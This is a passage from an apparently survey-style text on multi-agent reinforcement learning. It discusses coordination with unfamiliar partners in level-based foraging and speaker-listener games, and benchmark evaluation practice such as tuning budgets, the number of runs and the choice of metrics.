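A more direct way to prepare for new types is to choose the training partners carefully. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) use the idea of a best response, the policy that gets the highest return with a given partner. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without one. An agent that can follow every policy in the set, and can tell which one suits its current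 partner, can play a best response to any partner.

The paper's method, L-BRDiv, looks for such a set by training several pairs of policies at once. Each pair must get a higher return together than either member gets with a member of another pair. Two older methods, BRDiv and LIPO, instead penalize high returns between members of different pairs, with a fixed weight α on the penalty.

With the penalty, an incomplete set can score higher than a complete one. In one of the paper's other games, two agents earn 10 if they meet at corner A or B, 8 if they meet at C or D, and 6 for some combinations of different corners. LIPO's score is 36 − 48α for a set that covers all four corners and 40 − 40α for a set that covers only A and B, twice each. The second score is higher for every positive α. An agent trained with the second set never learns to meet a partner at C or D.

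In the foraging version, two agents must load each of three items together, and each successful load earns 0.33. They can collect the items in six orders, so the minimum coverage set has six policies. L-BRDiv found five of them in three runs and four in the fourth run. The learner got no information about its partner except through rewards, so it had to work out the partner's order over several episodes.

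The test partners were eight scripted agents. One always went to the closest item, one went to the furthest, and the other six each collected the items in one of the six possible orders. Agents trained with L-BRDiv's partners earned significantly more than those trained with BRDiv's or LIPO's. The test suits L-BRDiv well because six of the eight partners follow the orders that the method is designed to find.

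### Agents from separate training runs

Scripted partners usually work well with anyone who responds sensibly, while agents that trained together may rely on habits that only their own partner shares.

In a small card game from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents must pick the same card out of five. Agents trained with IPPO always succeed with their training partner, for example by both always picking green, but do no better than chance with a partner from another training run.

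A method called other-play prevents such habits by shuffling the colours and positions separately for each agent during training. But in the card game, other-play agents did no better than chance even with their own partner, because they had lost their arbitrary habit and had nothing to replace it with.

The paper's own method, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner's network focused its attention one step earlier, and training encourages both agents to focus on the same object. MATE agents picked the same card in 87% of games with their own partner and 82% with a partner they had not trained with. When trained without the shuffling, they did no better than chance with new partners, even though they still exchanged attention maps. The maps therefore help with new partners only if training also prevents arbitrary habits.

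The foraging test used forced cooperation with two agents and eight apples on a fully visible 12×12 grid. The researchers cut the time limit from 100 steps to 50, so the agents had to agree quickly on where to go. They trained each method 12 times.

| Method | Return with own partner | Return with a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.356 ± 0.057 | 0.229 ± 0.068 |
| MATE | 0.460 ± 0.002 | 0.446 ± 0.003 |

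The ranges are standard errors. IPPO agents kept 64% of their return with new partners, and MATE agents kept 97%. The drop for IPPO is uncertain, because it is about 1.4 times its standard error if the two averages are independent. MATE's advantage over IPPO with new partners is much clearer, at more than three standard errors.

Two MATE agents from different runs are only partly unfamiliar to each other, because they share an architecture and a channel for attention maps that a human or a differently designed agent would not have. The IPPO result is more informative about foraging itself, since those agents had no special preparation for new partners and still collected some apples with them.

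### Partners that adapt or want something else

A partner may also change its behaviour in response to the learner. *NestRL* prepares an agent for this by training in stages. In foraging, it starts with the three programmed partners described earlier, each of which seeks only its own type of food. It then trains a group of adaptive agents to work with these partners, and finally trains the NestRL agent with ten of the adaptive agents.

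The test partners were ten other adaptive agents from separate training runs. Each method played 500 episodes with them.

| Method | Success with the three scripted partners | Success with new adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 94% | 86% |
| Generalist (memory but no model of the partner) | 95% | 58% |
| LILI (learns to predict what happens next) | 95% | 50% |
| LIAM | 94% | 46% |
| LIAMX (LIAM with memory that lasts between episodes) | 93% | 38% |

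High scores with scripted partners don't guarantee success with adaptive ones. The paper's analysis of Overcooked, its main test game, suggests why. An agent that trains with scripted partners learns to wait until the partner has chosen a dish, so two such agents can each wait for the other to choose. NestRL trained with partners that wait, so it learned to choose first and did so in about 80% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for the other methods. The same problem may explain the results in foraging, where the agents have to settle on one food.

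In the foraging comparison, only NestRL trained with adaptive partners, so the results don't show that its network is better than LIAM's. When the other methods received the same training in Overcooked, LIAM's success rate rose from 50% to 70%, and LIAMX's rose from 35% to 92%, above NestRL's 82%. Which partners a method trains with therefore seems to matter more than how it models them.

Joint training can also prepare agents poorly for new partners in Overcooked. Agents trained with IPPO always succeeded with their own partners, but in only 18.75% of episodes with partners from other training runs. These new pairs often failed even when both agents had learned to make the same dish.

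Partners can also differ in what they can do. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model with no training on the game. With adaptive partners that could make every dish, it succeeded in 89% of episodes, compared with NestRL's 82%. With partners that could make only some of the dishes, and so could not always follow its lead, it succeeded in 33%, compared with 77% for a NestRL agent trained with such partners.

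In foraging, a partner may be able to help but have no reason to. Taylor-Davies and colleagues test this in their fruit-collecting version of the game, where the partner wants all, some or none of the fruit that the learner wants, depending on the episode. The learner sees the whole grid and a noisy cue about the partner's goals.

The GRILL method separates choosing a goal from reaching it. It first trains an agent to pursue different goals by imitating scripted agents, because all agents walk to an apple in the same way. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to decide which goal to pursue with its current partner.

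GRILL earned more reward than PPO, LIAM and OMG in all three situations. Over 90% of the fruit it tried to collect was worthwhile, while the other methods often went after fruit that gave them no reward. GRILL was slightly more likely than the others to miss a chance to cooperate, so its advantage came mainly from avoiding pointless attempts.

Learning to predict the partner's actions helped most when the learner had no cue about the partner's goals. It raised the average return by 142.6% with no cue, by 95.2% with a very noisy cue, and by only 5.5% with a clear one.

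### Swapping the listener

Three foods can be collected in six orders, and speaker-listener has six perfect codes. A foraging agent that can see its partner can quickly narrow down which order the partner is following. The partner's first choice of food leaves two possible orders, and its second leaves one. In speaker-listener, a message leaves all six codes possible, because message A, for example, could mean red, green or blue.

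Suppose two pairs train separately, each learns a perfect code, and the pairs then swap listeners. No message is inherently better than another in this game, so each pair is equally likely to learn any of the six codes. After the swap, each listener still uses its old code and goes to the right landmark one time in three on average.

Two landmarks are on average as far apart as the listener's starting point and the goal, with an average squared distance of 4/3. A listener that is wrong two thirds of the time therefore pays an average of

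(2/3) × (4/3) = 8/9 per step.

A listener that ignores the messages and waits at the centre of the three landmarks receives an average penalty of only 4/9, as calculated earlier. If it waited in the middle of the arena instead, the average penalty would be 2/3.

| Listener | Probability | Goals it gets right | Cost per step | Cost over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys, and the codes are identical | 1/6 | All three | 0 | 0 |
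| Obeys, and the codes agree on one goal | 1/2 | One | 8/9 | 22.2 |
| Obeys, and the codes agree on no goal | 1/3 | None | 4/3 | 33.3 |
| Obeys, average over all codes | | One on average | 8/9 | 22.2 |
| Ignores the messages | | | 4/9 | 11.1 |

These figures leave out the penalty for travel. Obeying an unknown code incurs exactly twice the penalty of ignoring it, wherever the landmarks are.

The effect on the total return is also large. Going to a wrong landmark gives a return of about −33.3, roughly the same as never moving. If a correct episode returns −10.7, as in the Edinburgh benchmark, the average return after a swap is about −26. A team that ignores its messages gets about −17, so a mixed pair from two excellent teams can do much worse than a team that never learned to communicate.

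Swapping partners between only two training runs is a poor test, because the two codes match completely one time in six. With five runs, there is a 91% chance that at least two have the same code. A more reliable test averages over all combinations of speakers and listeners from different runs.

Experiments with other learned languages show similar results. Benintendi and colleagues note that communication protocols learned by one team often fail with independently trained partners.

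### What would let strangers communicate

Even a better listener can't work out a new speaker's code within a single episode if it receives no rewards as input. When all six codes are equally likely, each landmark has a one-third probability of being the target whatever the message, so the listener's best option is to wait at the centre. Memory doesn't help, because the speaker can't see the listener and so can't react to it. In double speaker-listener, the partner's movements can reveal its code.

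Other-play would not create a shared code either. If the program shuffled the messages separately for the speaker and the listener, a fixed meaning for message A would be useless. The pair could still use patterns, such as repeating one message for red and alternating between two for green. But the choice of pattern for each colour would again be arbitrary, so two pairs could choose differently. If the program also shuffled the colours, the pair would have no basis for a code at all. Its listener would then receive a penalty of 4/9 per step with its own speaker as well as with a stranger. The pair would avoid misunderstandings only by giving up the benefit of communication.

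Changing the game could give separately trained pairs a reason to choose the same code. Suppose the three goals had different frequencies and each of the three messages carried a different reward penalty. The best code would use the message with the smallest penalty for the most common goal and the one with the largest penalty for the rarest. Agents from different pairs that found this code would understand each other without having met. Designers could also agree on a code in advance, but then the agents would no longer be strangers.

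The other solution is to give the listener several episodes with the same speaker. If the listener can see its rewards, it can usually identify the goal from a single reward, as described earlier, and so learn what the current message means. Once it has seen two different goals, it can work out the third message by elimination. This takes 2.5 episodes on average, as long as the speaker doesn't change its code. The listener must first learn to use rewards this way by training with speakers that use different codes.

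Papoudakis and Albrecht's 2020 experiments with unfamiliar partners, described earlier, suggest that learners do use rewards like this.

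## What success on both environments does and does not establish

The argument from good results on speaker-listener and foraging to a general method has five premises:

1. The two tasks differ in ways that matter.
2. The agents in each task received the kind of reward that the task's label suggests.
3. The researchers did not tune the method separately for each task.
4. Simple baselines leave room for improvement.
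5. Return measures how well the agents coordinate.

Neither game is competitive. Speaker-listener is cooperative, and foraging is cooperative or mixed-motive, depending on the rewards. The usual conclusion that the method generalises across cooperative and competitive tasks would therefore be too strong even if all five premises were true. Researchers need another game to cover competition, which is why the LIAM evaluation also includes predator-prey.

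### Whether the tasks differ enough

Speaker-listener requires agents to share a code, while level-based foraging requires them to meet at the same food. A trick that works in one is unlikely to help in the other, and algorithms that do well in one often do much worse in the other.

Both games also place agents and targets at random in every episode, so agents cannot solve them by memorising what to do at each time step. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first version of the StarCraft benchmark is predictable enough for agents to solve this way.

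Level-based foraging and speaker-listener differ in many ways at once, including what they hide, how often they give rewards and whether agents can send messages. If a method succeeds on one and fails on the other, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Both games are also short, with few agents and targets to reach in a small space, so success on both is little evidence that a method can handle long-term planning or very large teams.

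Testing on two environments is still better than testing on one. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) strongly recommends using more than one. It examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and found that many used a single environment. The most popular choices were StarCraft and the particle games, the family that includes speaker-listener.

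A reanalysis of published StarCraft results shows how much the choice of tasks within an environment can matter. It covered four algorithms on 14 maps, with five runs each. Across all 14 maps, QMIX was better than VDN. On a selection of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two performed equally well and VDN needed less training. Foraging gives researchers even more freedom, because they can choose the grid size, the number of agents and foods, and how far agents see. A claim that an algorithm works on foraging is therefore vague unless the researchers fixed the tasks in advance.

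### Whether the rewards match the label

A foraging result is evidence about mixed motives only if the agents' interests conflict in the version that the researchers used. In a sample of 14 foraging papers from 2025 and 2026, most don't claim that they do:

| How the paper treats foraging | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Calls its task cooperative | 10 |
| Rewards agents individually and treats their interests as partly separate | 2 |
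| Calls foraging mixed, but trains agents on one reward for the whole team | 2 |

The two papers in the last row are *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They share three authors, so they may reflect one group's wording rather than a common habit. Both present their methods as cooperative and don't claim success on mixed-motive tasks. The label could still lead a reader to cite their foraging scores as evidence of such success.

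The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that the rarity of individual rewards is a bigger problem than outright mislabelling. A typical foraging result and a speaker-listener result both come from cooperative tasks.

Some papers distinguish mixed-motive foraging from its fully cooperative variants. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls foraging mixed and rewards agents individually, but notes that one of its variants is fully cooperative because every agent has to help load every food. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the original game as mixed-motive and says it uses a fully cooperative variant.

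Conversely, *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* calls foraging fully cooperative but gives the formula for individual rewards, leaving it unclear whether the agents share a reward. This makes little difference if all agents must take part in every load, since their shares are then fixed.

The label arguably matters less for methods such as LIAM, where only one agent learns, because a fixed partner doesn't respond to its rewards. This reasoning doesn't apply to teams that learn together.

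### Tuning

An algorithm that needs different settings for each game is less general than one that works with the same settings everywhere. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm in their benchmark once per environment. SMPE was also adjusted between games, while LIAM kept nearly all of its settings.

Tuning can also create an apparent advantage by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method, all equally good, with three runs each, and reports the best average. That average will exceed the method's true performance by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of a single run. A baseline run with only one setting gets no such boost. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this error, but a method that had more settings to choose from may still have an advantage.

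Researchers need to give every method the same tuning budget, as Gorsane and colleagues recommend. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), which reviews research on agents that learn from recorded data, found no paper in its case study that controlled for tuning budget.

Single-agent research offers stricter evaluation methods. Researchers once tuned algorithms on a few Atari games and tested them on others, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that this has become less common. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead looks for the single hyperparameter setting that performs best across all its environments.

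Showing that an algorithm works on both games after separate tuning is still useful, because anyone who applies it to a new problem will probably tune it too. The Edinburgh benchmark tuned its settings on one foraging task and used them on six others, which is a modest test of whether they carry over.

The same algorithm can nevertheless produce very different results when different researchers run it. The table compares the benchmark's scores with those of Cardei and colleagues, who used foraging tasks with the same names in 2026. A score of 1 means the team collected all the food.

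| Task | IQL, benchmark | IQL, 2026 | QMIX, benchmark | QMIX, 2026 | MAPPO, benchmark | MAPPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, full sight | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two agents, two-cell view | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Three agents, full sight | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Three agents, two-cell view | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

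QMIX nearly solves the three-agent task with full sight in one study and collects almost nothing in the other. The benchmark reports each algorithm's best point in training, which raises its scores a little but can't explain a gap this large. Settings, training length and software versions may all contribute. Gorsane and colleagues found similar disagreements about QMIX on a StarCraft map, some of which remained after they accounted for game version and training length. A new method that beats QMIX in one paper might therefore lose to a better-tuned QMIX in another.

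### Small numbers of runs

Two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently, so researchers need several to estimate its average performance. For two methods whose runs have the same standard deviation σ and whose true averages differ by δ, a standard approximation for the number of runs needed per method is

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

If two methods differ by one standard deviation, each needs about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each needs 64 runs if they differ by half a standard deviation, and 400 if they differ by a fifth of one. With five runs, the usual number in the studies described so far, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more.

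These figures are consistent with *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, which concludes that finding the best algorithm on a task can take hundreds or thousands of runs. The paper recommends experiments that explain an algorithm's behaviour instead of only ranking it.

Papers often don't report how uncertain their results are. About a third of the 75 papers in Gorsane and colleagues' analysis gave no proper estimate of uncertainty. Singh and colleagues repeated the analysis for 29 papers published between April and December 2022 and found little improvement.

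Gorsane and colleagues propose a protocol with ten training runs per method by default, 95% confidence intervals, published raw data and 320 test episodes for the best policy from training. Ten runs would still be too few to detect many small differences, but they would make it much easier to spot a method that usually works and occasionally fails completely.

Small samples are less of a problem when effects are large. SMPE solved a three-agent task on which every other method scored zero, and detecting a difference that large does not require 400 runs.

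### Whether simple baselines leave room

Simple algorithms already come close to the best possible score on both two-agent foraging and speaker-listener. A new method that also does well on them has passed a basic check, but it can improve on the simple algorithms only in speed or reliability.

Harder tasks leave more room to show an improvement, but the comparison can still be weak if the paper leaves out the strongest simple algorithms. None of the 29 papers that Singh and colleagues reviewed used IA2C or MAA2C, the two best algorithms on most of the benchmark's foraging tasks, and only about one in six used MAPPO. More recently, Xu and colleagues compared their method with nine others and Wu and colleagues compared theirs with five, but neither comparison included IA2C, MAA2C, IPPO or MAPPO.

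Researchers can make foraging much harder by requiring three or more agents to load each food together, or by using larger teams. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs foraging with 5, 10 and 15 agents on a 20×20 grid, where each agent sees only three cells in each direction.

### What return leaves out

Teams that collect all the food earn equal returns, but some may have worked together more smoothly than others. Cardei and colleagues measured this difference by recording what happened each time agents tried to load a food item.

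The failed-load rate is the share of attempts in which the loading agents weren't strong enough together to collect the food. A synchronisation failure is a failed attempt in which the agents next to the food were strong enough together, but not all of them loaded. Throughput is the number of foods collected per time step. Each algorithm was trained five times on a shared reward, the sum of the agents' individual rewards, in episodes of at most 50 steps.

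| Task | Algorithm | Return | Failed-load rate | Synchronisation failures | Foods per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, full sight | MAPPO | 0.984 | 53.2% | 3.4% | 0.167 |
| | IQL | 0.994 | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.194 |
| Two agents, two-cell view | MAPPO | 0.981 | 50.5% | 6.0% | 0.120 |
| | IPPO | 0.981 | 50.7% | 5.7% | 0.122 |
| | IQL | 0.990 | 24.2% | 0.9% | 0.146 |
| Three agents, full sight | MAPPO | 0.984 | 56.3% | 1.6% | 0.160 |
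| | IPPO | 0.992 | 57.1% | 2.0% | 0.171 |
| | IQL | 0.303 | 58.0% | 2.2% | 0.033 |
| | QMIX | 0.033 | 20.6% | 1.0% | 0.003 |
| Three agents, two-cell view | MAPPO | 0.872 | 62.4% | 1.7% | 0.123 |
| | IPPO | 0.785 | 69.4% | 2.3% | 0.102 |
| | IQL | 0.625 | 52.0% | 4.3% | 0.070 |
| | QMIX | 0.239 | 26.7% | 3.3% | 0.031 |

With two agents and full sight, MAPPO and IQL have almost the same return, but IQL's failed-load rate is 65% lower and it collects 16% more food per step. These averages imply that a MAPPO team takes about 12 steps to finish and an IQL team about 10. Return doesn't reflect this difference because foraging has no time penalty and both teams finish well before the limit.

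The confidence intervals are narrow enough to establish the difference in speed, but not the difference in return. Establishing the difference in return would take roughly 15 to 30 runs of each algorithm.

The failed loads are harder to interpret. In this two-agent task, both agents must load every food together, and about 94% of MAPPO's failed loads happened when only one agent was next to the food. An agent that arrives first loses nothing by trying to load while it waits, so a high failed-load rate may reflect harmless waiting. Throughput and synchronisation failures are better evidence that the IQL teams coordinated more smoothly.

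These measures can't replace return. QMIX, for example, has the lowest failed-load rate in both three-agent tasks but also collects the least food.

For the three-agent tasks, Cardei and colleagues also measured how evenly the agents took part in successful loads:

balance = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

Here pᵢ is agent i's share of all participation in successful loads, and N is the number of agents. A team whose agents all participate equally scores 1. A team of three in which one agent participates twice as often as each of the others scores 0.95.

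With full sight, MAPPO and IPPO scored almost the same, at 0.932 and 0.937. With a two-cell view, MAPPO scored 0.854 and IPPO 0.781, and MAPPO's agents also worked with a wider range of teammates. MAPPO had higher return and throughput in that task too, so the extra measures there support the same ranking as return.

Return measures what the designer chose to reward, so a designer who cares about speed can add a penalty for each step, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did in the original game. Cardei and colleagues tested a similar change in their own game, in which agents waste time if they choose the same job. They penalized these conflicts and retrained three algorithms. Conflicts fell by 22.4% for one algorithm, 11.7% for QMIX and only 3.8% for IQL, while the original return changed by less than 0.4% for each. The penalty reduced conflicts, but the algorithms still behaved differently in ways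 that return did not capture.

Another useful measure for foraging is the share of an agent's attempts that go towards goals worth pursuing. Taylor-Davies and colleagues report it alongside return and use 20 training runs per method.

In speaker-listener, slowness already lowers the return, but the return depends on both how well the listener understands messages and how efficiently it moves. Researchers could separate these skills by randomly swapping the meanings of the messages for a whole episode. If the listener relies on a perfect code, the team's average return should fall from about −10.7 to about −26, as it does when two trained pairs swap listeners. The return should stay the same if the listener ignores the speaker.

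### The case for small environments

Small games run fast enough that researchers can correct many of these problems. At the slowest speed in the Edinburgh benchmark, simulating two million steps of foraging takes about eight minutes on one processor thread. A hundred runs would take about 14 hours, not counting the time the algorithm spends learning. Few research groups could do that many runs in StarCraft, where a step can take ten times as long. Versions of foraging written in JAX reduce its simulation time further.

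Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as whether cooperation is forced, how far agents can see or whether they share rewards. For example, when Lowe and colleagues kept the landmarks in fixed positions in speaker-listener, they found that older methods could learn to communicate. In a large game, it is much harder to trace a failure to a single cause.

A result from a small game can also refute a general claim, although it can't prove one. For example, IA2C does as well as MAA2C on the benchmark's large foraging task, so a centralised critic doesn't always help. A counterexample counts only if the method had suitable settings and enough training. QMIX's score of 0.03 on the three-agent task in the 2026 study doesn't show that QMIX can't learn the task, since it scored 0.84 in the benchmark.

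Gorsane and colleagues defend fixed sets of tasks on similar grounds. They want more tests of generalisation, but they note that endlessly varied tasks can make results less precise. They think smaller advances on familiar tasks are sometimes better.

### What unfamiliar partners add

Most tests on both games do not pair agents with partners they have never met. Some larger collections of games do test this. In Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers place trained agents in groups with agents they did not train with. Gorsane and colleagues, whose protocol covers only cooperative tasks, mention Melting Pot as one effort to evaluate agents in competitive and mixed settings.

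Testing agents with partners they did not train with can detect habits that work only within one team, such as a private code in speaker-listener. The results still depend on which partners the test's designers chose. An agent may do well with all of them and fail with a different kind. Researchers who use the same partners for years may also adapt their methods to those partners.

Researchers can use a small game to test agents with new partners. Benintendi and colleagues used foraging to compare how agents scored with their own training partners and with partners from other runs. *ROTATE* (2025) also uses foraging to study teamwork with unfamiliar partners. In its version, the two agents always have to load food together and receive identical rewards, so it doesn't test how they handle a conflict of interest.

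Even with a separate test set, a result shows that an agent can cope with new partners only if researchers report it separately for partners that were not in the training set. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, defines one set of opponents for training and another for testing, but allows the two to overlap.

### A stronger test

A better test could use the same foraging task with two kinds of reward, keep each method's settings fixed throughout, and include partners set aside in advance.

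In this task, two agents collect four foods on a 10×10 grid within 25 steps. They see the whole grid, and some foods are light enough for one agent to lift. Forced cooperation must be off because it would remove the conflict between the agents.

In one version, each agent is rewarded for its own share of the food, by the standard formula. In the other, each agent receives half of the summed reward. Without the halving, the average reward per agent would be twice as large in the second version as in the first, and a method might do better or worse only because its settings suit one reward scale better than the other.

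In some foraging tasks the agents may collect everything despite their conflict, so the two versions would give the same team return. To check that the rewards matter, the design includes the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which two agents that both grab the large food leave a quarter of the total value behind.

Individual rewards should lead good learners to grab food for themselves, so a lower team return doesn't necessarily mean that a method failed. Researchers need to say beforehand whether they claim that the method maximises each agent's own return or that it helps agents cooperate despite an incentive not to.

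IA2C, MAA2C and IPPO serve as baselines for the new method. VDN and QMIX can serve as baselines only when the agents share a reward, because they break a single team value into one value per agent. If the new method has the same limitation, its results can't support a claim about mixed-motive settings.

The researchers try 20 candidate settings for every method, with three runs of each on three tuning tasks: speaker-listener and a smaller foraging grid with each of the two kinds of reward. To compare scores, they rescale speaker-listener returns so that −17 (a team that ignores its messages) becomes 0 and −10.7 (a nearly perfect team) becomes 1. For each method, they choose the setting with the best average and use it everywhere, with new random seeds.

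With 30 runs for each combination of method, reward and task, the test can detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Four methods, two kinds of reward and two tasks then require 480 runs. If each run has 20 million steps, the simulation takes at most about 670 hours on one thread, or 21 hours on 32 threads, excluding learning time.

**The partners.** After training, each agent plays with four kinds of partner:

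- the partner it trained with;
- agents from other runs of the same method with the same kind of reward;
- agents that trained with the other kind of reward;
- scripted agents, and agents trained with a different algorithm, none of which the researchers used for training or tuning.

Thirty runs give 870 ways to pair a first agent from one run with a second agent from another. Because each agent appears in many of these pairings, the results are not independent, and researchers should base their confidence intervals on the 30 runs.

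Pairing agents that have different rewards can reveal a weakness that ordinary tests don't reveal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average return of an agent that learned to divide the food falls from 0.5 to 0.31 if its new partner grabs the food. An agent can therefore succeed every time at cooperative foraging and still do badly when its partner has different interests.

Researchers would report team return, each agent's return and throughput for every pairing. Different results would support different claims:

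| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High team return with shared rewards | The method can train a cooperative foraging team |
| The method reaches its stated aim with individual rewards, and the dilemma check shows that the rewards matter | It can also train agents whose interests partly conflict |
| Similar returns with agents from other runs | Its agents don't depend on the habits of one training partner |
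| Good returns with the partners set aside in advance | Its agents can cope with those kinds of unfamiliar partner |

A claim about competitive tasks would need one more game, such as predator-prey, with the same settings as before.
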